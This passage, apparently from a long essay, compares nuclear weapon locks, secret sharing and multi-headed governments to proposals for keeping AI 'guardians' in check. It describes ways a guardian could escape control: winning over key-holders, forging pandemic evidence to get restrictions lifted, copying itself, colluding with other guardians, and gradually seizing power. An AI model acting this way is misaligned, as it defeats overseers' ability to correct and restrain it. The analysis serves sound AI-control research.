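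He also addressed the worry that a lock might block a valid order. Commanders could keep the code at any level they chose, and in an emergency they could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon. That would restore both the old readiness and the old danger.

The Air Force and the Navy resisted locks on the weapons they alone controlled. They argued that the code might not arrive in wartime, and one Air Force general warned that enemy agents could use the locks to "dud" the entire force of silo-based Minuteman missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred to rely on discipline, the two-person rule and psychological screening. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in *When your security is too secure* (2025) that senior generals also resisted because they disliked Kennedy and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. Their technical objection was still reasonable,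 and it applies equally to off-switches for guardians.

### Minuteman and the eight zeros

Launching a Minuteman missile now takes at least four people. Two officers work in each underground control centre, according to *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account by Wiese. They first use a code to enable the missile to accept a launch command. They must then turn a key and several switches together to send one "launch vote", and the missile needs votes from two separate crews. If one centre tries to block a valid launch, other centres can override it, so a single rogue crew can neither fire a missile nor prevent its use.

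An officer in Wiese's account claims that the system has no single point of failure. In October 2010, however, having five separate control centres gave little protection against a fault in their shared network, and all five lost normal communication with their 50 missiles for about three-quarters of an hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that messages had got out of step and jammed the network, apparently because of a broken part. Communication returned once crews isolated one centre and shut it down.

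Former launch officers and the Air Force still disagree about how well codes protected these missiles. Bruce Blair, who had served in a Minuteman crew, alleged in 2004 that the code for enabling the missiles had been 00000000 for years and that the crews knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military denied this to Congress. The military's reply, quoted at greater length by Commonplace Facts (2020), describes a procedure in which crews enable the missile and two control centres then order the launch, using codes that neither centre stores.

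Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. One from 1973 says the code switches were normally set to 00000000, and the launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. He also quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977, which describes a project to remove the enabling code from the control centres so that one officer could sleep on duty without the other being able to launch. Schlosser says that more than one of his own sources confirmed the all-zero setting.

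The official history matters more than the digits because, if the code was in the control centre, the crew already had everything needed to enable the missiles, and the lock added little to the two-person rule. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) also distinguishes the Minuteman code, which controlled the launcher, from a permissive action link, which is inside the weapon and still protects it if somebody removes the weapon from the missile.

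### Submarines without a coded lock

American Trident submarines keep their launch keys in a safe, and the crew needs a combination that arrives by radio. British submarines also carry Trident missiles, but without permissive action links, according to UK Defence Journal. The prime minister is the only person who may order a British nuclear strike, yet the launch key is aboard the submarine, as The Japan Times (2025) reported after Keir Starmer visited HMS Vanguard. Authority and ability are in different places, with no code to connect them. (The government was less forthcoming in 1995, when Hansard's *HL Deb 07 March 1995 vol 562 c18WA* (1995) records a minister declining to say whether the missiles would have coded locks.)

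This choice favours "always" over "never". If an enemy destroyed London, nobody might be left to send a code, and a submarine that needed one would be useless as a deterrent. In return, Britain accepts that only procedure and the crew's loyalty prevent an unauthorised launch. The designers of a guardian that had to work after an attack on its overseers would face the same choice, but they would have much less reason to trust its loyalty than Britain has to trust its crews.

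### When several checks fail together

Locks and rules also depend on people following procedures. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto a bomber, thinking the warheads were dummies. The bomber flew to Louisiana the next day, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised what it had carried. The Air Force's inquiry found that staff at both bases had become lax about the rules for handling weapons. The people who removed the missiles from storage, drove them to the aircraft, loaded them and flew them should all have noticed the warheads.

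The checks did not fail independently, because the crews had the same bad habits and each could assume that an earlier one had looked. The following July, three officers from a Minot missile crew fell asleep while responsible for launch code devices, though the codes stayed in locked containers, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Officers who have cheated together are also a poor check on each other, and in 2014 the Air Force removed 92 missile officers from duty over cheating in their monthly exams, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*.

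None of these failures led to a launch or a nuclear explosion, and no officer is known to have fired a nuclear weapon without permission. That is a good record, although probably few officers wanted to. It shows that layers of locks and rules can work despite a lot of carelessness, but it is little evidence of how well they would work against a determined and capable opponent.

### Splitting a secret

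The first permissive action links used a four-digit code that could be divided between two people. This is a crude way to split a secret, because someone who knows two digits has only 100 combinations left to try instead of 10,000, and if either person dies, half the code is lost.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). It divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them are enough to rebuild it and k − 1 reveal nothing. Doing this with padlocks would be clumsy. In a puzzle Shamir mentions, eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six are present, which would require 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

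His method hides the secret in a polynomial, a formula made of powers of x. For a three-of-five rule the formula is

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

where s is the secret, and a and b are random numbers. The five holders receive f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) and f(5). Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can work out s.

A small example uses arithmetic on a clock with 17 hours, numbered 0 to 16. If s is 7, and a and b both happen to be 2, the shares are 11, 2, 14, 13 and 16. The first three holders can recover the secret by calculating

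3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 33 − 6 + 14 = 41

which is 7 on the clock, after two full turns of 17. The first two holders alone would get 27, or 10 on the clock, and would still have to add the missing share. Since that could be any number from 0 to 16, so could the secret. Real systems use numbers far too large to guess.

The internet relies on a similar arrangement. Its domain name system translates names into numerical addresses, and digital signatures protect the answers from forgery. Checking these signatures ultimately depends on one key at the top of the system. ICANN, the organisation that manages the system, keeps this key in secure devices at two sites in the United States and normally uses it at four public ceremonies a year. Each site has seven trusted volunteers from outside ICANN, and at least three must take part to activate a device. Seven other people hold shares of the secret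 that protects the key's backups, and any five of them can reconstruct that secret.

Emergencies have disrupted even this careful system. In February 2020, ICANN postponed a ceremony because a safe would not open and a locksmith had to drill into it. Two months later the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling, so some of them sent their keys to ICANN's staff and watched the ceremony by video. This temporarily gave the staff more control than the rules were designed to give them. It did no harm, but somebody who wanted to misuse the keys would also ask for an exception during an emergency.

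### Keys for AI

AI developers already use a version of the two-person rule. Anthropic said in May 2025 that access to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, required authorisation from two people. This makes it harder for one employee to steal the weights. But both people work for the same company, which can change the rule at any time.

Two proposals would instead divide the keys among institutions. Buterin proposes that three international bodies authorise AI chips every week, while multi-sovereign deterrence would have states share off-switches. Keys could be used to control AI at several points, and each point leaves a different gap.

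| What the keys control | If the holders do nothing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored model weights | Nobody can start the model | A copy that is already running needs no key |
| Large training runs | The run cannot begin | Developers may train in secret or use less computing power |
| Emergency shutdown | The model keeps running | An attacker can stop the holders from communicating |
| Weekly permission to run | The model stops | An attacker can disable the model by delaying one message |

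Bellovin's distinction between launchers and weapons also applies to AI models. Locks on a data centre resemble the Minuteman codes, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model on other machines. A lock that stayed with the weights would be more like a permissive action link, but the weights must be unlocked before the model can run.

The always/never dilemma also applies here. Suppose each of Buterin's three bodies fails to sign in one week out of 100, because of a dispute, a cyberattack or a clerical error, and the failures are independent. If all three signatures are necessary, the chips have a 79 per cent chance of stopping at least once in a year. If two are enough, the chance is only 1.5 per cent, but two captured bodies could then keep a dangerous system running. Frequent stops may be acceptable for a temporary brake on AI development, but they would not be for a guardian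 that people rely on to intercept pathogens.

### A lock on something that can argue

Nuclear locks have only had to resist human beings, because a warhead cannot study the officers who hold its keys or offer them anything. A guardian with bad goals could spend years trying to win over its key-holders. If it had a 2 per cent chance each month of succeeding with a particular holder, it would have a 91 per cent chance of doing so within ten years.

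Some nuclear practices would help. Minuteman officers must turn their keys at the same moment, so persuading one of them this year and another next year achieves nothing. Shares of a secret are more vulnerable, because a guardian could collect them one at a time. The holders could prevent this by regularly replacing all the shares, which makes the old ones useless. The Air Force similarly changes the Minuteman launch codes every year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

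Deception is harder to deal with. A missile crew mainly has to confirm that an order is genuine, and codes are good at that. People holding the keys to a guardian would have to judge whether its request was justified, often using evidence the guardian had supplied. It could forge signs of an imminent pandemic and ask them to lift a restriction so it could respond. Five honest holders might all agree, even with every lock working as designed. To check the guardian's claims, they would need their own laboratories and sources of information, and enough time to use them.

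If the guardians themselves held the keys, they might be better at spotting forged evidence, but they could also make deals with one another. Requiring consent from both people and AIs would be safer, since guardians who conspired would still have to fool someone outside their group. But people would then be the slowest part of the system, and perhaps the easiest to mislead.

Unlike a warhead, a guardian that can write software might also make a copy of itself that no key controls. Shared keys are therefore better suited to the inert equipment a guardian needs, such as armed drones or machines that synthesise DNA, than to the guardian itself. Even then, the keys would restrain the guardian only while it could not build or steal the same equipment elsewhere.

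## Whether power shared among a few stays shared

Dividing the keys to dangerous equipment among several guardians helps only while the guardians stay independent. If one gradually gains control of the rest, it controls all the keys. Collegial executives, which are governments headed by several people of equal formal rank, have faced the same danger for more than two thousand years. Some of the best known ended with one person in charge, and others collapsed.

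### Ambition against ambition

James Madison considered a similar problem in *Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution. He wanted to stop any branch of government from slowly absorbing the powers of the others, and he did not think written limits would be enough. He argued that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and that the people who run each branch also need the "constitutional means, and personal motives, to resist encroachments". A president who vetoes a bill that would weaken the presidency may care only about his own position, but he still protects the public from an overly powerful legislature.

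Madison added that the members of each branch should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay, because otherwise their independence would be "merely nominal". A guardian would depend on computing power, electricity and repairs in the same way. If its data centre belonged to another guardian, it could not resist that guardian for long, even if the rules allowed it to. Madison also wanted each branch's defences to match the danger it faced. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he favoured splitting it into two chambers. By the same reasoning, designers who expected one guardian to outgrow the rest should divide it.

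Motives are harder to arrange. A guardian without ambition would not try to seize power, but it might not object when another guardian took over its work. Madison's method might therefore require designers to make each guardian want to keep its own role. That desire is close to a drive for self-preservation, which could make a guardian resist its human overseers.

American politics did not work quite as Madison expected. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that politicians compete mainly as members of parties, so a Congress controlled by the president's party has little reason to resist him, and the branches seriously check each other only when different parties control them. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, a single party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832. If Levinson and Pildes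 are right, the checks have been weak for most of that time.

The best-known congressional investigations of presidents took place when the opposing party controlled at least one chamber. According to New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government*, Congress investigated Watergate, illegal spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran-Contra affair when Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. The House of Representatives has since impeached Donald Trump twice, both times under Democratic control.

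Another legal scholar, Gregory Elinson, argues that how far Congress restrains a president depends partly on whether one party controls both branches, but also on disagreement within a party. In 2021 ten House Republicans voted to impeach Trump and seven Republican senators voted to convict him. This disagreement within the party provided some check on him, but the Senate still fell ten votes short of a conviction.

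Guardians that share values could fail to check each other, as branches of government can when one party controls them all. Suppose five guardians all believe that a newspaper is helping terrorists by publishing a laboratory's methods, and one of them shuts the paper down without authority. The other four may do nothing because they approve of the result. This could happen without any deal between them, even if rival companies built them. Each such exception would leave the guardian that broke the rules a little stronger.

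Guardians with opposed values would defend their own powers more strongly, but they might also block a necessary closure just to weaken a rival, as opposing parties sometimes do with legislation. The most promising combination may be guardians that agree on what counts as a catastrophe but disagree about much else.

### Governments with several heads

Collegial executives have tried most of the rules that designers might consider for guardians, including vetoes, majority votes, short terms and a rotating chair.

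| Executive | Members and main rules | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Roman consuls, traditionally from 509 BC | Two, elected for a year; each could veto the other | Generals with loyal armies overpowered the system in the first century BC |
| Second Roman triumvirate, from 43 BC | Three, with joint emergency powers | Two remained after 36 BC, and one won a civil war |
| French Directory, 1795–1799 | Five, deciding by majority; one seat changed hands each year | A general seized power with the help of two directors |
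| Soviet leadership after Stalin, from 1953 | About ten on the top committee, with no fixed terms | One member defeated his rivals by 1957; colleagues removed him in 1964 |
| Yugoslav presidency, until the early 1990s | Eight, one from each republic and province; the chair rotated each year | Deadlock in 1991, followed by war |
| Uruguayan council, 1952–1967 | Nine, six from the largest party and three from the next | Voters restored a single president |
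| Swiss Federal Council, since 1848 | Seven, whom parliament elects for four years; the presidency rotates each year | Still governs |

Rome's two consuls shared power for more than four centuries, and each could veto the other, but a veto is useful only if the person using it is safe. In 59 BC the consul Bibulus tried to block a land law proposed by his colleague, Julius Caesar. Caesar's supporters attacked Bibulus in the Forum, and he spent most of the rest of his year in office at home. Caesar had already made a private pact with Pompey and Crassus, which historians call the first triumvirate. Crassus died in battle in 53 BC, and four years later Caesar and Pompey were at war.

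The second triumvirate, of Octavian, Antony and Lepidus, ruled with legal authority, but in 36 BC Octavian won over Lepidus's soldiers and forced him out while Antony was away fighting the Parthians. Octavian defeated Antony five years later and became Rome's first emperor.

In September 1797, three of France's five directors used troops to remove the other two and many newly elected royalist deputies. The purged legislature elected two replacements, so five people still governed, but the three had shown that soldiers could settle a political dispute. The constitution offered no quick, lawful way out of a deadlock between the directors and the legislature. In November 1799 two directors, Sieyès and Ducos, joined General Bonaparte in overthrowing the government. Bonaparte became the first of three consuls, and within five years he was emperor.

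Stalin's successors first arrested the colleague they feared most, Lavrenty Beria, who controlled the secret police. They seized him in June 1953 and had him shot that December. In 1957 most of the Presidium, the party's top committee, tried to dismiss Nikita Khrushchev as party leader. He insisted that the larger Central Committee should decide, and the defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, had military aircraft fly its members to Moscow. Khrushchev won, expelled his main opponents from the leadership, and within months dismissed Zhukov as well.

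Yugoslavia's collective presidency had one seat for each of the country's six republics and two provinces, so that no nation could dominate the others. By 1991 Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, had put allies in charge of both provinces and of Montenegro, which gave him four of the eight votes. That May, Croatia's member was due to become the presidency's head. He needed five votes and got four, which left the body that commanded the army without a head. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June, and fighting soon began. A group of protective superintelligences could fail in the same way if one of them quietly took control of several others and left them in their positions.

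Uruguay gave up its council by vote, not through a seizure of power. The economy had stagnated, critics blamed the council for slow and divided government, and in 1966 voters chose to return to a single president. In 1973 an elected president closed parliament with the army's support. A council might have been harder for the army to use in this way, although it would have faced the same economic crisis and guerrilla war.

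### What Switzerland had

The Swiss Federal Council's internal rules are fairly ordinary. Its seven members decide as a group and defend their decisions in public. The presidency rotates each year, and the president chairs the meetings but can't give the others orders. Yugoslavia also rotated its chair, and Rome's consuls served for much less time than Swiss councillors do.

The more important differences seem to be outside the council. Parliament elects each member separately, and in 2007 it refused to re-elect Christoph Blocher, the most prominent politician in the country's largest party. The cantons have their own governments and police forces. Since 1874, citizens have been able to force a national vote on a new law by collecting enough signatures. The army has no general in peacetime, because parliament appoints one only when it expects a large mobilisation. A councillor who wanted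 to rule alone would have to overcome all of these as well as six colleagues.

The council's early history supports this explanation. Its members now come from several parties, but until 1891 they all belonged to the same broad liberal camp. From Levinson and Pildes's argument, we would expect such colleagues to be poor checks on one another, yet none of them took over.

The outside limits also mattered when the council had extra powers. Parliament gave it wide emergency authority at the start of the Second World War. The council was still using some of this authority in 1949, when Swiss voters narrowly approved a constitutional change that restored their say over emergency laws.

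Switzerland is still weak evidence because it is only one survivor. It is also small, rich and neutral, and we can't tell from a handful of cases which of its features kept power shared. The choice of cases may also be misleading, because people remember the triumvirates for ending in civil war. Few people have heard of San Marino's heads of state, who have served in pairs since the thirteenth century, each pair for six months. Bosnia and Herzegovina has had a three-member presidency since 1996, but an international official can impose laws there.

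Whether shared power appears to have lasted also depends on when someone looks. In 100 BC, Rome would have been the obvious success. By the traditional dating, its consulship had already lasted more than twice as long as the Swiss council has today.

### When three are steadier than two

Shared rule can last even with no outsider to enforce it. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed how in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each member of a ruling group has some power, and any members who together hold more than half of the total can expel the rest. Those who remain divide everything among themselves, so each member would rather belong to a smaller group, provided that it survives. Expelled members never return, and nobody can make a binding promise.

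Suppose three guardians have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them have more than half of the total power and could expel the third. But the stronger of those two would then have more than half of the remaining power and could expel the weaker. The weaker one can foresee this, so it refuses to join. Every pair that could overthrow the group of three is unstable in this way, so all three stay.

A change in one guardian's strength can upset this balance. If the strongest grows from 5 to 8, it has more than half of the new total of 15 and can expel both of the others. But being the strongest is not always an advantage. If a fourth guardian with a power of 10 joined the original three, it would dominate any smaller group it belonged to, so none of the others could safely plot with it. The original three would have 12 of the 22 units of power and know that their own group is stable, so they would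 expel the newcomer.

If the members are nearly equal, the only stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each being twice the previous number plus one. Here is how it works for small groups:

- Two members are unstable, because one is always slightly stronger and can expel the other.
- Three are stable, because any pair that expelled the third would itself be unstable.
- Four or five shrink to three, because three members have a majority and will then stay together.
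- Six also shrink to three, because the three strongest have slightly more than half of the power.
- Seven are stable, because three members are too weak to expel four, and any larger group of plotters would go on to shrink.

Five nearly equal guardians would therefore become three. The French Directory also went from five members to three in 1797, but the match may be a coincidence, and the legislature then elected two replacements.

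This result is a poor reason to build seven guardians. If the members were exactly equal, neither member of a pair could expel the other, and the stable sizes would be 1, 2, 4 and 8. The stable sizes also depend on how much power an expulsion takes. If it took more than 70 per cent of the total, five nearly equal guardians would be stable. Four of them could expel the fifth, but the four would then shrink to three, so whichever one expected to go next would refuse to help. The 70 per cent would have to describe what force can achieve, because a charter that required four votes would offer little protection if three guardians could disable the other two.

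The model also assumes that everyone looks ahead and can act in time. Antony had good reason to protect Lepidus, because without Lepidus, Antony would be Octavian's only remaining rival. But Antony was far away with his army.

The arrangement also depends on the guardians distrusting each other. If the guardians with powers of 3 and 4 could read each other's code and bind themselves never to fight each other, they could safely expel the one with 5. Binding promises might prevent a war between guardians, but they could also remove the distrust that had kept the third guardian safe.

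### How one member escapes the rest

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik studied dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. The cause was clear for 303 of them. Insiders, such as ministers, generals and members of the dictator's inner circle, removed 205, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

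These figures show that a dictator's colleagues are often able to remove him. They leave out dictators who died naturally in office or left by a lawful process, so insiders overthrow fewer than two-thirds of all dictators. The colleagues may also replace him with another dictator, as happened in Tunisia in 1987, when Zine El Abidine Ben Ali removed the president and took his place.

Svolik also explains how a leader who starts as the first among equals can escape his colleagues' control. No court will enforce their agreement to share power, so they can deter him only by threatening to overthrow him. That is a drastic response to a small offence, such as giving an ally control of the police, and it might fail. The colleagues may therefore let the offence pass. Each offence he gets away with makes him stronger and the next rebellion riskier, until they can no longer threaten him.

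Svolik calls the earlier stage contested autocracy and the later one established autocracy. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi all reached the later stage, and none of them lost power to his inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam, and a popular uprising brought down Gaddafi.

Most leaders do not become secure from removal by their colleagues. Suppose a leader needs five successful power grabs to become secure, and his colleagues have an even chance of removing him each time. He will succeed all five times only 3 per cent of the time. If his colleagues stop only one attempt in five, perhaps because he hides what he is doing, his chance rises to 33 per cent.

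Regular meetings can make power grabs harder to hide. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that politburos, governing councils and legislatures with respected rules give a leader's colleagues better information, which allows joint rule to survive when it would otherwise break down. Svolik adds that better information prevents colleagues from rebelling over a misunderstanding.

But people can see a power grab and still fail to stop it. Svolik's main example of successful institutions was China, whose top bodies had met regularly and followed formal rules since the reforms of the 1980s. In 2018 China openly abolished the two-term limit on its presidency, and Xi Jinping later began a third term.

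Leaders can also weaken the people around them. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, describes how dictators appoint loyal people to posts that call for competence. A guardian with influence over appointments could do the same by favouring auditors that rarely find anything wrong.

### Guardians in place of politicians

Guardians might be much better than politicians at watching one another. Each could let the others monitor its communications and its use of computing power at all times. If this allowed them to stop 90 per cent of power grabs, a guardian that needed five successes in a row would have only a one in 100,000 chance. But this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the others shared a blind spot, the same trick might work five times. They might also see everything and still misread a rival's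 intentions.

Guardians could also punish small offences more proportionately than a dictator's colleagues could. Boix and Svolik describe rebellion as a crude punishment, and it was often the only one those colleagues had. Guardians could reduce an offender's computing power by a tenth for a month, if somebody else controlled the supply. They could suspend and store a suspected guardian, then restore it if the suspicion proved false.

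Milder penalties for losing would also give a guardian less reason to strike first, because it would expect to survive a defeat. Beria's colleagues had him shot, but after 1957 Khrushchev gave his defeated rivals minor posts, and Georgy Malenkov, a former premier, ended up running a power station.

AI guardians would not die as people do, so they would avoid some of the crises that deaths have caused among human rulers. Stalin's death started a struggle for power, and the death of Crassus left Caesar and Pompey facing each other without a third partner. However, an AI that had escaped its colleagues' control, as Stalin did, might stay in power forever.

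Fixed terms could limit how long each guardian holds power, as death does for human rulers. With five guardians, a new one from a different team could replace the oldest each year, so that none served for more than five years. But this would work only if each accepted retirement. Caesar started a civil war when his opponents tried to make him give up his command, which would have left him open to prosecution.

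The ability to make copies is more dangerous. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu fell from power in 1989 after the army stopped using force against protesters, but a guardian could use copies of itself instead of soldiers and would then not need to share power with allies. It could also copy itself much faster than a politician can fill a government with supporters. With enough spare hardware, its power might rise from 5 to 8 in a few days, before the guardians with 3 and 4 could respond.

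Limiting each guardian's hardware would therefore matter more than giving them all equal votes. The Swiss example suggests leaving the supply of hardware and electricity to several outside organisations, letting people appoint and retire the guardians, and keeping armed forces out of any guardian's control. But a Swiss councillor always needs taxpayers, officials and police officers, whereas a guardian with enough robots and factories might need no outside help. The suppliers would have to keep testing how long each guardian could run without them, and stop guardians from building their own power stations or chip factories.

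## Whether a federation of checking AIs is still a singleton

If several guardians managed to keep sharing power, the world might still, in effect, have only one protector. Five guardians that settle every dispute by a vote, and always enforce the result, would have much the same effect on everyone else as a single guardian that thinks slowly. Advocates of mutual checking want to avoid the dangers of a single guardian, so they need to know whether a federation would avoid them.

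### What the definition includes

A singleton in Bostrom's sense need not be one machine or one ruler. It could be a democratic world republic, in which people with quite different aims elect representatives to decide policy.

Two of his other examples have no government. One is a moral code that requires its followers to treat each other better than they treat outsiders. Once enough agents follow the code and can check who else does, the rest have a selfish reason to join. If the code also guided behaviour closely enough for the whole world to coordinate, he would call the result a singleton. In the other, all sufficiently advanced agents come to hold basically the same values. He counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense.

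This concept is much wider than the usual idea of a single authority. It might even include Vincent Ostrom's system of many centres under general rules, if the rules were self-enforcing and prescribed enough of what the centres did. A system whose only rule banned the use of force would probably not qualify, because the centres could still do as they liked about everything else.

Bostrom's account suggests three tests for a federation of guardians:

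- Decision: is there one highest procedure for settling what happens?
- Supremacy: can the federation prevent any threat to its own position, from inside or outside?
- Coordination: can it solve problems that require the whole world to act together?

The decision and supremacy tests come from his definition. He adds that every singleton can solve global coordination problems, but he doesn't say that every world able to solve them is a singleton.

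### Five federations

The table applies the tests to five ways of organising the guardians.

| Arrangement | Decision | Supremacy | Coordination | Singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, including over the charter | Yes | Yes, if the majority can overpower the rest | Yes | Yes |
| Vetoes only | Unclear | Yes, if everyone has to obey the vetoes | Only by forbidding things | Open |
| Separate domains | Only if somebody settles disputes between them | Not against one another | Within each domain | No, unless there is an arbiter |
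| Mutual deterrence | No | No | Only while each of them gains | No |
| Same values, no charter | No formal procedure | Yes, while no outsider is strong enough to resist | Yes, if they can communicate | Yes, in the broad sense |

Under majority rule, any three of the five guardians could rewrite the charter, so nothing in it would limit them for long. They could expel the other two or take control of taxation. Supreme power would belong to the majority rather than to any one guardian. But if the outvoted two could successfully resist by force, the federation would not be a singleton, even with a highest decision procedure written into its charter.

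In the veto case, each guardian can block any action by a government, a company or another guardian, but none can order anyone to act. John C. Calhoun, a nineteenth-century US senator who defended slavery, wrote that negative power makes a constitution and positive power makes a government. By that standard, these guardians would form a constitution but not a government. They could end an arms race by forbidding the weapons and stop anyone from building a rival guardian, but they could not organise a worldwide vaccination campaign. The definition of a singleton does not settle whether the power to forbid is enough to qualify. The charter would also have to specify whether one guardian could veto another's veto, and whoever interpreted that clause might have the final say.

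If the guardians had separate domains, one might deal with pathogens, another with computer networks and a third with nuclear weapons. Each would be supreme in its own field but would not be a singleton, because Bostrom allows several singletons to exist at once only if they are too far apart to affect each other. These guardians would affect each other constantly. If hackers took over a machine that makes DNA, for example, both the pathogen guardian and the network guardian could claim the case. A court that could settle such disputes and enforce its rulings would be the highest authority, even if it rarely met.

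The separation might not last either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that specialised AIs will need to coordinate, and that this may easily produce a group that can act as a single agent.

Mutual deterrence is the clearest case of an arrangement that is not a singleton. Each guardian survives because attacking it would do the attacker too much harm, and no common procedure protects it. If the guardians could make binding promises, they could agree on such a procedure, but they would then have a charter and no longer depend on deterrence alone.

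The hardest case is a group of guardians with shared values and no charter. Suppose outbreaks begin in five cities, and each of five guardians has enough vaccine for one city. All five want to save as many lives as possible, but if they cannot communicate, each may send its vaccine to the worst-hit city, leaving the other four with nothing. Hendrycks gives a similar warning, using a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which neighbourhoods become highly segregated even though everybody wants some diversity. Guardians with shared values therefore also need a way to settle who does what, though a simple means of communication might be enough. Their values must also concern the same outcome, because two guardians that each want to rule the world are enemies even though they have the same ambition.

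Building the guardians in separate laboratories may not be enough to avoid a singleton. Five guardians could have different builders, different hardware and no common charter, and still amount to a bad singleton if they all held the same wrong values.

### Negarchy

Some political theorists think there is an alternative to both a single authority and a collection of rival powers. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney (2007) argues that security depends on avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy, and he calls the alternative "negarchy". Takashi Inoguchi's 2008 review of the book defines anarchy as the absence of authoritative order, hierarchy as order through subordination, and negarchy as order through mutual restraint.

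Deudney distrusts hierarchy because governments kill people too. According to Campbell Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Deudney fears that nobody could restrain or escape a world state that became tyrannical.

His historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861, which he describes in *The Philadelphian system* (1995). The Union was not a full state, because it had no monopoly on legitimate violence and the individual states kept their own militias. But those states had too little independence for the Union to be an ordinary system of separate countries. Fear of disorder helped create the Union. When debtors in western Massachusetts rebelled, the state's militia refused to suppress them, which increased support for a stronger central government. The founders designed the Union around mutual restraint and considered having two executives, like Rome's consuls, but they chose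 one because an army in the field needed a single commander who could act quickly.

The American states never agreed on who had the final say in the Union. Calhoun thought the people of each state did, while Senator Daniel Webster and other nationalists thought a national majority did. For decades, politicians put off the conflict over slavery by admitting free and slave states in pairs, which kept the Senate balanced. Then Minnesota and Oregon joined as free states in 1858 and 1859, leaving 18 free states and 15 slave states. The South seemed unable to recover its position without expanding into the Caribbean. Amending the Constitution required the consent of 25 of the 33 states, so each side could block the other. The Civil War settled the question and ended the system after 74 years.

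The restraints also did far more for the Union's members than for anyone else. Deudney notes the Union's many aggressions against Native American peoples, and the balance between free and slave states helped to preserve slavery. Guardians might restrain each other just as well and still do little to protect people from what they do together.

### A third option or a singleton with checks

Bostrom's term "singleton" depends on whether the world can act as one, while Deudney's "negarchy" depends on whether anyone can use power without restraint, so a world federation could be both. Deudney concludes that security now requires a mutually restraining world government. If that government could enforce its decisions, it would probably be a singleton for the same reason as Bostrom's democratic world republic.

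The early United States looks more like a third option, although it governed only part of the world. It could make common decisions about many things, but nobody had established whether it could overrule a large group of determined members. A federation of guardians could remain in the same position as long as no serious dispute tested whether it could overrule its members.

Craig thinks a federation like this would not be safe enough. He agrees with Deudney that nuclear weapons are incompatible with a world of independent states, but argues that only a world state with a monopoly on war-making weapons could solve the problem. He takes his idea of a world state from Wendt's *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), which defines it as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. If a federation lacked the monopoly on weapons, a nuclear power could defy it and perhaps start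 the war it was supposed to prevent. A guardian that kept its own weapons could do the same.

Deudney answers that a world government would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could leave out the military apparatus that makes ordinary states dangerous to their own people. This is less reassuring about guardians. They would have no foreign enemies either, but they would have to stop hostile AIs and bioterrorists, sometimes within hours, and the tools for this could also be used against the public.

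*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) proposes an arrangement that has much in common with negarchy. Governments would have AIs with explicit values, such as transparency and due process, that check the AIs of companies and of other branches of government. Companies' AIs would also check the government's. The paper appeals to the American founders for the principle that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. The two sides would still need a way to settle the kind of dispute that divided Calhoun and Webster.

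### The charter as a point of failure

A federation that can coordinate gains the main benefits of a singleton, including the power to stop arms races, and may have other advantages over a single machine. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines a single superintelligent authority whose mandate must be renewed periodically. It suggests that having several systems with different objectives would change the analysis, especially of how well the arrangement withstands failure and whether it subjects people to domination.

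But all the guardians would depend on one charter. If its list of dangerous organisms left out mirror bacteria, guardians with completely different designs might all recognise the danger but be forbidden to act.

The guardians could amend the charter, but an easy amendment rule would weaken every other rule. Suppose destroying a building takes four votes out of five, while amending the charter takes only three. Three guardians could lower the four-vote requirement to three and then destroy the building. If each guardian wrongly approves 5 per cent of the time, as in the earlier voting example, a wrongful decision becomes about 39 times as likely. Requiring all five to approve an amendment would prevent this, but a single hostile guardian could then keep mirror bacteria off the list forever.

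The charter must also say who may join and, unlike the US Constitution, whether members may leave. Adding new guardians could upset the balance between the existing ones, as new states did in the Senate. If a guardian could leave and keep its weapons, the federation could not protect its own supremacy, but a ban on leaving would give no lawful way out to a guardian that correctly suspected the rest of turning hostile.

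The guardians would probably also share systems, such as a membership list and a store of evidence, and an attacker who altered either could mislead them all.

A looser arrangement would avoid these shared failures, but it could not guarantee protection everywhere. Suppose five guardians each protect one region, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of failing over some period. The chance of losing at least one region is 9.6 per cent, but the chance of losing all five is only about three in a billion. Now suppose the guardians protect the whole world together under a charter that has a 2 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, and nothing else can go wrong. The chance of losing any region falls to 2 per cent, but the chance of losing all five rises to 2 per cent, because a fatal flaw in the charter would affect every region.

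Both arrangements lose a tenth of a region on average. The common charter is safer if one region's failure would doom the others, as a failure to stop an engineered pandemic might, while separate protection is safer if the surviving regions could contain the damage and rebuild.

### Degrees of unity

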